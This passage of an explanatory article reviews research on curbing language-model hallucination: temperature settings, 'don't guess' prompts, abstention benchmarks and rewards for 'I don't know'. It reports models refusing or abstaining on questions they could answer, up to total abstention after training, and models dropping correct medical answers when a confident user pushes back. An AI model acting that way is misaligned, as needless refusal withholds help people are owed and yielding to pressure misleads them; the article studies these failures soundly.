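This result is plausible for TruthfulQA. A popular misconception may appear often in the training text, so the model may rank it first, and lowering the temperature would then make it more likely. But the main score measured word overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best type of prompt averaged only 0.19. This score can be low for a true answer in different words and high for a false answer that repeats much of the reference, so the study doesn't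 show how many false statements either remedy prevented.

### Most confident errors survive resampling

If bad luck in sampling caused confident errors, asking again should often produce a different answer. Huang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 confident errors from the tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, taking ten new samples for each question at several temperatures. The original errors came from greedy decoding, so at T = 0 the models gave the same false answer every time.

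| Temperature | Same false answer, Mistral-7B | Right answer, Mistral-7B | Same false answer, Qwen3-8B | Right answer, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

At T = 0.7, about 68% to 72% of the new samples repeated the same false answer, and at most 7.1% were right. Most of the rest failed in other ways. A related setting, top-p, limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. Setting that share to 90% barely changed the result, and 67.8% of Mistral's samples still repeated the error.

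The paper describes these percentages in two ways. In its appendix, 68.4% is a share of the new samples, as above, but in its main text it is the share of errors that resampling reproduced. The main text's description may fit the numbers better, because a three-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 should recur about 86% of the time at T = 1, much more than the 44% in the table. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but under either description most of these errors recurred at T = 0.7.

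Huang and colleagues started with questions that the models got wrong at T = 0, so resampling could only help. On questions that the models had got right, the same randomness would have introduced some errors, so the table doesn't support using high temperatures either. The experiment does show that lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 would make these false answers more frequent.

### A higher temperature can correct the confidence score

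Changing the temperature can also improve calibration, but it usually has to be raised, not lowered. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that an RLHF model appeared badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that raising the temperature largely fixed this.

This works because a higher temperature moves extreme probabilities closer together. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 98% and 2%, a ratio of 49 to 1. At T = 2, the ratio falls to 7 to 1, and the model's confidence in its first choice drops to 87.5%. If such answers are right about 87.5% of the time, that confidence is accurate. At T = 0.5, the ratio rises to 2,401 to 1, and the confidence rises to 99.96%.

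An operator can use the adjusted figure as a confidence score and still show the model's top-ranked answer. This correction doesn't change the answer, so it doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers by itself. It helps the operator set a meaningful threshold, such as 80% confidence, and withhold every answer below it.

Better calibration doesn't help separate true answers from false ones, though. With two options, adjusting the temperature doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence, so withholding the least confident fifth would remove the same answers before and after the correction. With more options the ranking can change somewhat, but a single temperature for all questions adds no information about which answers are true.

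### Many current models don't allow a lower setting

By late 2026, developers could no longer lower the temperature on many commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 that include a temperature can return an error. Anthropic also tells developers to omit the setting for Claude Fable 5.2. On the older Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, any value other than the default returns an error, as Anthropic explained when it released Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts other values, since a November 2026 release note describes how they can affect its text watermark.

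Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default temperature of 1.0, because a lower value may make the model loop or perform worse, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. This contradicts the usual advice to use a low temperature for tasks that need precision.

Some newer Google models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, ignore the temperature setting. In a blog post, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach cites this from Google's migration guide, which also marks the setting as deprecated. EvoLink, an AI vendor, quotes Google's warning that future generations of models will return an error instead. On the current models, a request with a temperature of 0 still succeeds, so an operator may not notice that the setting has no effect.

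OpenAI also restricts temperature. A thread on its developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, includes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 because the model supports only the default of 1. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept other values only with reasoning turned off. People who run open models on their own computers can still choose any temperature.

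## Does telling a model not to guess stop it guessing?

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though Kalai and colleagues had told it to answer only if it knew. Similar instructions have worked elsewhere. In one medical test, a single cautionary prompt cut GPT-5's error rate from 65% to about 8%. In other tests, such prompts reduced errors much less, or reduced them a lot but also lost many correct answers.

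People use several kinds of prompt to reduce hallucination. Some tell the model not to invent things, or warn it that the question may contain mistakes. Some let it abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Others ask it to reason step by step before answering, or show it its own answer and ask it to check. A prompt can also state a scoring rule or supply documents, but these add more than an instruction, so later sections cover them.

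### A prompt can move the threshold for answering

An instruction such as "answer only if you are sure" leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthday, but it can change how readily the model answers. In the simplest picture, the model answers when its internal signs of knowing something exceed a threshold, and the instruction raises that threshold.

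Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong when it answers all of them. The table shows how two instructions might change these numbers.

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Withholds 40% of right and 40% of wrong answers | 36 | 24 | 40 | 40% |
| Withholds 5% of right and 80% of wrong answers | 57 | 8 | 35 | 12% |

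The first instruction prevents 16 wrong answers, and a test that counted only errors would show a 40% reduction. But each answer the model still gives is as likely to be wrong as before. The model just answers less often, losing 1.5 right answers for every wrong one it avoids. The second instruction loses about one right answer for every eleven wrong ones it prevents.

In general, an instruction not to guess lowers the error rate among the answers a model gives only if it makes the model withhold a larger proportion of its wrong answers than of its right ones. The model needs some internal sign of which answers are likely to be wrong, and the instruction has to make the model act on it. Models have such signs, but they are imperfect, and preference training can make them less reliable.

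### A warning about false medical details

The best evidence that prompts can work comes from medicine. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Physicians validated the cases. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted a hallucination when a model elaborated on the invented detail instead of questioning or ignoring it.

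The study tested six models under three conditions: default settings, a prompt designed to reduce hallucination, and a temperature of 0. This produced 5,400 outputs. Medical Economics (2025) describes the prompt as a one-line caution that the input could contain inaccuracies.

The caution lowered the average hallucination rate, the share of cases in which a model accepted the invented detail, from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, falling from 53% to 23%, so the other five models fell from about 69% to 48% on average. Temperature 0 brought no significant improvement, as one would expect if elaborating on the invented detail was already the model's most likely response.

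A follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-5, again by inserting one fabricated detail into otherwise standard cases. It reports that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, and that a single mitigating prompt reduced this to 7.67%.

| | Default | With the mitigating prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% | 33% |
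| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o by default but better with the cautionary prompt. A ranking of models tested without such a prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how they will behave in a service that uses one.

These effects are large enough to clearly justify including the warning for this particular failure. But the failure is unusually well suited to a prompt. The model only has to stop treating an unfamiliar term as real, and the warning directs it to the likely source of error. It needs no missing facts about serum neurostatin, since there are none. A similar warning wouldn't help DeepSeek-V3 produce a correct birthday, because that does require a missing fact.

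The experiments also don't show whether the warning makes models cast doubt on real but rare laboratory tests. Every case contained an invented detail, so a model that cast doubt on every laboratory test it read would have scored perfectly. To find out, researchers would need to run the same prompt on cases with no invented details.

### Permission to say "I do not know"

Huang and colleagues did measure how many correct answers are lost when models are told not to guess. They took 4,422 answers, half right and half wrong, that four tuned models had given with a confidence of at least 0.95. They then asked the questions again, telling the models to reply "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. They counted an error as removed if the model now abstained, hedged or gave the right answer. They had decided beforehand that an acceptable remedy must keep at least 97% of the right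 answers.

| Model | Errors removed, ordinary prompt | Errors removed, "I do not know" prompt | Right answers kept, "I do not know" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 7.8% | 97.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.0% | 98.7% |
| Tülu 3 (after DPO) | 0.5% | 18.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% |

Mistral and LLaMA met the 97% requirement, but mainly because the instruction hardly affected them. The small reductions in the table overstate the instruction's effect, because some errors also disappeared in the control (first column), where the models received the ordinary prompt. Subtracting these leaves a reduction of about 4 percentage points for Mistral and 2 for LLaMA.

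Qwen3-8B responded very differently to the same prompt. It dropped 449 of its 600 confident errors (about three-quarters) and 209 of its 600 right answers (about a third), so the prompt separated the two to some extent. On this evenly divided set, the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 50% to 28%.

In normal use, though, confident right answers outnumber confident errors. In the main comparison between base and tuned models, Qwen3-8B gave 5,140 confident right answers and 1,768 confident wrong ones. If the prompt had the same effect on these answers, it would remove about 1,320 errors and 1,790 right answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong would fall from 26% to 12%, but the model would lose about four right answers for every three errors it avoided. That might be acceptable in a medical service but probably not in a trivia app.

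An operator could also get part of this benefit without changing the prompt. When Huang and colleagues withheld the least confident 30% of Qwen3-8B's confident answers, accuracy among the rest rose from 73.8% to 82.0%. The prompt would leave about 55% of the answers, with 88% accuracy. If the trend continued, withholding answers by confidence until the same share remained would give about 86% accuracy. This rough estimate suggests that most of the prompt's gain came from answering fewer questions.

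Another table in the paper seems to mix results from different models. It shows LLaMA-3-8B making 5.6% fewer confident errors with the prompt and keeping 65.2% of its right answers, which would mean the prompt loses about a third of right answers for little benefit. But in the more detailed table, whose counts add up, the 65.2% belongs to Qwen3-8B.

The models had made all of these errors with high confidence, which makes this a hard test. The prompt may do better on less confident errors, but a filter on the model's probabilities can already catch many of those.

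### Asking the model to check its answer

Huang and colleagues also tried a second turn, in which they showed each model its answer and asked it to review the answer carefully. They told the model to repeat the answer only if it was certain, and otherwise to correct it or say "I do not know".

| Model | Errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0% | 99.3% |
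| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 93.6% |
| Tülu 3 (after DPO) | 99.5% | 1.9% |

In the review, Tülu dropped almost every answer it was asked to check, including nearly all the confident errors but also 407 of the 415 right answers.

Qwen3-8B abstained readily when the first prompt allowed it to, but usually kept an answer once it had given one. Tülu did the opposite, keeping 92% of its right answers under the first prompt and almost none under the second. A prompt that works well on one model can therefore be nearly useless or harmful on another of similar size.

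Asking a model to review its answer gives it no new evidence. It still has only its parameters and its earlier answer to work from, so it can catch a slip but can't independently check a name or a date.

The methods in this study that didn't rely on prompts also removed few confident errors unless they lost many right answers. Majority voting over five samples removed only 1.5% to 6.3% of confident errors, though it kept at least 98.6% of right answers. DoLa, which adjusts the final token scores using those from an earlier layer, removed 2.2% to 6.2%. A filter that withheld answers when the model spread its probability over many tokens removed 28% to 65% at its original setting, but kept as few as 53.5% of right answers. After the researchers adjusted the filter to meet the 97% requirement, it removed only 4.8% to 8.3%.

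### Questions that have no answer

Permission to abstain helps more when a question has no answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of these rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

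The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most did poorly on most sets, and larger Llama models were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones. A system prompt that described when a model shouldn't answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without a significant loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate).

That is encouraging, but a model can keep the same precision while refusing more of the questions it should answer. Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. A model declines 50 of the unanswerable questions and 5 of the answerable ones, so its precision is 91%. With a new prompt it declines 80 and 8. Its precision is still 91%, but it now declines 60% more answerable questions.

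In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt telling the model to refuse when the evidence was insufficient. It was a baseline for their main method, which adjusts a model's internal activity to make it abstain. They used LLaVA-1.6 7B, an open model that reads images, on four sets of questions about pictures, and Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, on four sets of text questions from AbstentionBench. The table shows the share of answerable questions that each model got right and the share of unanswerable ones that it declined. The mathematics row is an average over three of the four text sets.

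| Questions | Answerable, no prompt | Answerable, with prompt | Unanswerable, no prompt | Unanswerable, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: altered questions (UNK-VQA) | 37.5% | 6.1% | 33.2% | 93.8% |
| Images: right option missing | 81.1% | 75.7% | 32.3% | 56.1% |
| Images: options don't fit the question | 78.8% | 73.8% | 65.3% | 87.2% |
| Images: question doesn't fit the picture | 76.3% | 63.0% | 78.1% | 97.1% |
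| Text: mathematics | 71.3% | 67.5% | 71.0% | 82.4% |
| Text: facts to combine (MuSiQue) | 48.3% | 36.0% | 83.3% | 90.9% |

In every row, the prompt made the model abstain more on unanswerable questions but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones. In the first row, it made LLaVA refuse almost everything. In the second and third rows, the same model gained more than 20 percentage points on unanswerable questions and lost only about 5 on answerable ones.

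The three middle sets of image questions also pair each solvable question with an unsolvable version of it, so a model can't do well by always answering or always refusing. With the prompt, the share of pairs that LLaVA handled correctly rose from 24.6% to 37.7% when the right option was missing, and from 37.2% to 50.5% when the options didn't fit. When the question didn't fit the picture, the share fell from 53.4% to 52.3%. The prompt helped the model tell solvable questions from unsolvable ones on two of the three sets, but on the other it mostly made the model refuse more often.

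Hasanov and colleagues also tried filtering the mathematics answers by confidence, rejecting those with low token probabilities. With this filter, Qwen3.5-2B got 68.9% of the answerable questions right and handled 84.9% of the unanswerable ones correctly, better than with the prompt on both measures. These are small models, and larger ones may follow such instructions more selectively, but any claim for an abstention prompt should include a comparison with confidence filtering.

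### What an "Unknown" option does

A question's format can also encourage a model to abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic questions. The models had to decide whether a conclusion was true given some statements, and every question in the main test had a definite answer. The test used 500 questions each from the FLD and FOLIO sets and three commercial models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

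The extra option reduced accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano changed the most. On FLD it abstained on 69.4% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%.

Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". When Ling and colleagues removed the third option from the questions on which models had abstained, the models got about 66% of them right. The researchers conclude that models partly imitate the form of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty, and call the effect "abstention inflation".

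The experiment shows that a small change in format can make models withhold answers they could have given. But 66% isn't much better than the 50% expected from random guessing. A model that knew the answers to about a third of the questions and guessed the rest would get about the same score. The models also averaged 79% on the full set, so they tended to abstain on questions that were harder for them.

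The published averages also show that the extra option made the answers the models gave more reliable, even though accuracy fell. Without it, the models got about 79% of the questions right and 21% wrong. With it, they got 59% right and about 6% wrong, and abstained on the rest. They withheld about a quarter of their right answers and 70% of their wrong ones, so the share of their answers that were wrong fell from 21% to 9%. In terms of the threshold example, the option did separate right answers from wrong ones, but the models lost about four right answers for every three wrong ones they avoided.

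The same option had little effect on four sets of multiple-choice questions covering science, medicine, general knowledge and logic, where the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time. Changing the true-or-false labels to letters barely altered the results, so the labels don't explain the difference. It may be because FLD and FOLIO also include puzzles whose correct answer is "Unknown". The researchers left these out of the main test, but models that have seen many such puzzles may expect a third answer.

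### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Writing out intermediate steps can help when the answer follows from information the model already has, as when DeepSeek-R1 counts the letters in a word. A person's birthday doesn't follow from other facts, so reasoning about it at length doesn't help a model that hasn't learned the date.

Reasoning can even make a model less likely to detect that information is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they were built on: DeepSeek-R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 (both 70 billion parameters), and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 (both 32 billion). The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have, and they also did worse on mathematics and science questions, where such training usually helps most. They often invented the missing information and then used it to solve the problem.

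The researchers then varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it got no better at abstaining on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and got worse on another.

The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer, so a user who read only the answer would miss a useful warning. An instruction to carry any doubts from the reasoning into the answer therefore seems worth testing.

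These results mostly concern models trained to reason, rather than ordinary models asked to think step by step, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The system prompt described above did raise abstention in reasoning models, so this kind of training doesn't stop them from responding to instructions.

The training stage also seems to matter. In the Tülu 3 family, abstention improved on most kinds of question through SFT and DPO, then fell after RLVR. DPO also increased these models' confident errors on answerable questions, so a model can get better at recognising unanswerable questions while becoming more confident in its wrong answers to others.

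### Small changes in wording

Even a prompt that works in testing may not work on a slightly different version of the same question. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 models on eight sets of questions. Depending on the set, they shuffled the answer options, reordered the solved examples in the prompt, or paraphrased the text, none of which should matter.

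Changing the prompt hardly affected average accuracy but changed many individual answers. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across versions of the prompt, yet it changed its answer to 60.5% of the questions at least once. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy and changed 31% of its answers. The other large models in the comparison changed between 50% and 60%.

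One question concerned a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B gave different answers when the researchers shuffled the options. Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, which is wrong and carries known risks in pregnancy. The two mistakes look the same in an ordinary test, but rephrasing the question would expose only Llama3-8B's.

On TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions, the largest model from each family changed only 17% to 23% of its answers when the prompt changed. Most of its errors persisted, as one would expect of falsehoods learned from training text.

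These percentages rise with the number of versions tested, because one different answer is enough for a question to count. The models were also fairly old, and the researchers scored each option by the probability the model assigned to it instead of letting the model write an answer. They didn't vary any instructions against guessing, so the study doesn't show how fragile those instructions are.

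A single before-and-after comparison can mislead. If an operator adds "don't guess" to a prompt and a familiar error disappears, the model might have changed that answer after any small edit, and the new instruction may have broken another answer that nobody checked. A fair test would try several paraphrases of the instruction, compare them with equally long edits unrelated to guessing, and count the right answers lost as well as the errors removed.

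### Pressure from the user

What the user types afterwards can also weaken a system prompt's effect. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review of systems that interpret medical images, describes results from EchoBench, a test in which a confident user asks the model to confirm a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the commercial models tested, abandoned a correct answer in 46% of these trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 59%. For specialist medical models such as LLaVA-Med, the figure exceeded 95%, though the review attributes some of this to a failure to follow instructions at all. Models changed their answers most often when the user claimed to be a senior physician.

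These are older models, and answers about medical images may be harder to defend than answers about well-known facts. But here the model starts with the right answer and drops it when the user disagrees, so raising its threshold for answering might not help. An instruction to admit uncertainty could make this worse if the model treats a user's confidence as evidence that its answer is wrong. An operator would have to test for this over several turns, with both mistaken and valid corrections from users.

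## Does it help to reward admitting ignorance?

Small open models make far fewer false statements after training that gives some credit for "I don't know" and deducts points for errors. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 53% of questions to 21%, while its right answers fell by about one percentage point. But the same kind of reward can teach a model to abstain on almost everything, including questions it would have got right.

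### Stating the penalty in the prompt

"Answer only if you are sure" doesn't tell a model how sure it should be. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose that each question state how errors count, which they call an "open rubric". A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the user requires. A guess with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

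p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

| Required confidence (t) | Penalty for an error | Average score, 30% guess | Average score, 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, where any guess is worth making. An earlier version of the paper gave the penalty at 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3.

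The prompt has to state the penalty for wrong answers, and the score has to apply it. If the score counts only right answers, a model scores higher by guessing when unsure, despite the stated penalty. If the prompt leaves the penalty out, the model has no indication of whether the user wants a best guess, as in a quiz, or only a reliable answer, as with the weight limit of a lift.

Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions and stated the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more often as the required confidence rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

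In one simple check, each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered the models' scores because it removed some right answers along with the wrong ones. When the prompt stated the penalty for wrong answers, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. With a penalty of zero, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

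These tests left the models themselves unchanged. A developer can also use such a score as the reward in training.

### A reward with three outcomes

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. These scores match the 50% row of the table, but they stay the same for every question.

Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. The table shows the results for three possible groups of eight answers.

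| Group of eight answers | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 2 abstentions, 2 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 1 right, 2 abstentions, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0 right, 2 abstentions, 6 wrong | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The same reward of 0 therefore discourages the model from abstaining on questions it often gets right and encourages it to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong. If the reward depended only on whether an answer was right, all eight answers in the last group would earn the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them.

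Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows average results without retrieved documents. "SFT with abstentions" means fine-tuning with "I don't know" as the answer to every training question that the model got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Method | Llama right | Llama wrong | Llama abstained | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
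|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 15.7% |
| SFT with abstentions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

With the three-way reward, Llama avoided about 30 wrong answers for every right one it lost, and Qwen about 12. RLHF slightly increased the number of wrong answers in both models. The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention.

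When the models did answer, about 40% of their answers were still wrong, down from 62% for Llama and 73% for Qwen. This is unsurprising, because the reward favors guessing whenever a guess is more likely to be right than wrong. Filtering the original model's answers by confidence would probably have worked less well, because Wei and colleagues found that the untrained Llama model gave many wrong answers on CRAG at every level of confidence.

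When the prompt included retrieved documents, Llama's right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4% after training and its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost none of the methods answered correctly, Llama abstained 84.5% of the time after this training, but gave false answers to nearly all of them when trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

### How much should "I don't know" earn?

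If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns r, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. An abstention reward of 0.5 therefore sets the same 75% threshold as a 3-point penalty for wrong answers with no reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on Llama with retrieved documents. The last two columns show each version's score per 100 questions, with abstentions earning nothing.

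| Abstention reward | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but their measure deducts one point per error. If an error counts three times as much as a right answer, the more cautious version is better, even though it lost six right answers to avoid fewer than four wrong ones.

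Even a small reward for abstaining can make a model much more cautious when it knows very little. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for an abstention and nothing for an error, so guessing was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 10%. Qwen3-4B got only 2.7% of SimpleQA questions right before training, so most of its guesses fell below that threshold. In the main version of the experiment, training reduced its wrong answers from 71% to 13% and its right answers to 1.8%.

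*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. It used two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and again gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Abstention reward | Granite right | Granite wrong | Granite abstained | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
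| Before training | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

Qwen could already answer "I don't know" before training. Compared with that starting point, training with a reward of 0 for admitting ignorance lost about ten right answers per 100 questions and avoided almost no errors. A reward of 0.3 removed about as many right answers as wrong ones. Jha and colleagues describe moderate rewards as reducing errors without a severe loss of accuracy, which seems generous for Qwen. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump from 7% to 100% abstention is much too large to be chance.

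The opposite problem appeared on open-ended mathematics questions. Granite almost never abstained before training, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward, and after training with an abstention reward of −0.25 it never abstained. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it before reinforcement learning on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". With an abstention reward of −0.5, the resulting model got 35% of questions right and 26% wrong. Reinforcement learning alone had produced 66% right and 34% wrong, so adding the fine-tuning step led to 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 31 fewer right ones.

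### Why training can end in constant abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how a sensible penalty can make a model abstain on everything. Suppose a model would be right 90% of the time on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The penalty for an error is 4.5 points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 82% confidence. Answering an easy question gains 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4.

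The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But the same parameters determine whether the model answers any question, so learning to avoid hard questions can also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Because the losses are larger than the gains, training makes the model answer less often overall.

Once a model rarely answers, it has little chance to recover, because training has few correct answers to reward. If P is the probability of answering, the learning signal is proportional to P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50%, about 0.01 when P is 1% and 0.0001 when P is 0.01%.

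The β penalty for moving away from the starting model, described earlier for RLHF, may not prevent this, because Che and colleagues show that its pull shrinks by the same factor. The total penalty for ceasing to answer is also small. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, it is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points when β is 0.01.

Average reward can rise during training even if the model is only learning to abstain. Always abstaining scores 0, which is an improvement for a model that started with a negative score.

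Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a mix of trivia questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from about 100% to below 1%. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

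The result held in all three runs with the small model. A 7-billion-parameter version, run once, also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 more, but then began answering again. These experiments deliberately created the conditions for collapse and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so they don't show how common the problem is in ordinary training.

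The explanation fits the medical results, though. Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it attempted. It mostly stopped answering when the reward implied a threshold of 50%, and stopped entirely at 65%. Qwen was right on 71% of its attempts, above every threshold in the experiment, and it kept answering questions at all of them.

GRPO adds another difficulty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If a group contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets a value of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9. A right answer in its place would get +2.65. When answers are this rare, training encourages any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong, even if the developer wanted the model to answer only when it was at least 90% confident.

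Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, which is meant to make a model answer when it is at least 50% confident. Che and colleagues suggest that the training questions for TruthRL were also easy enough, partly because of the retrieved documents, that answering earned a positive reward on average. That may not be the whole explanation. Without documents, both untrained models scored below zero on CRAG, yet after training with the three-way reward, Llama still answered 55% of the questions and Qwen 34%.

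### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

*KARL* also reports that the three-way reward led to constant abstention, most severely when training used small batches of questions. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Every such group pushed the model towards abstaining before it had learned to find more right answers.

The reward depends on whether any answer in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers earn 1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward, which ignores groups with no right answers. The second stage uses the new reward for every question.

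The table compares this method with the researchers' own version of the three-way reward. They trained both on general questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and also tested them on biomedical questions from BioASQ.

| Model and questions | Prompt only: right / wrong | Three-way reward: right / wrong | KARL: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | 38.7% / 55.3% | 34.9% / 11.5% | 42.7% / 16.7% |
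| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | 55.8% / 43.9% | 39.0% / 4.0% | 57.7% / 9.5% |
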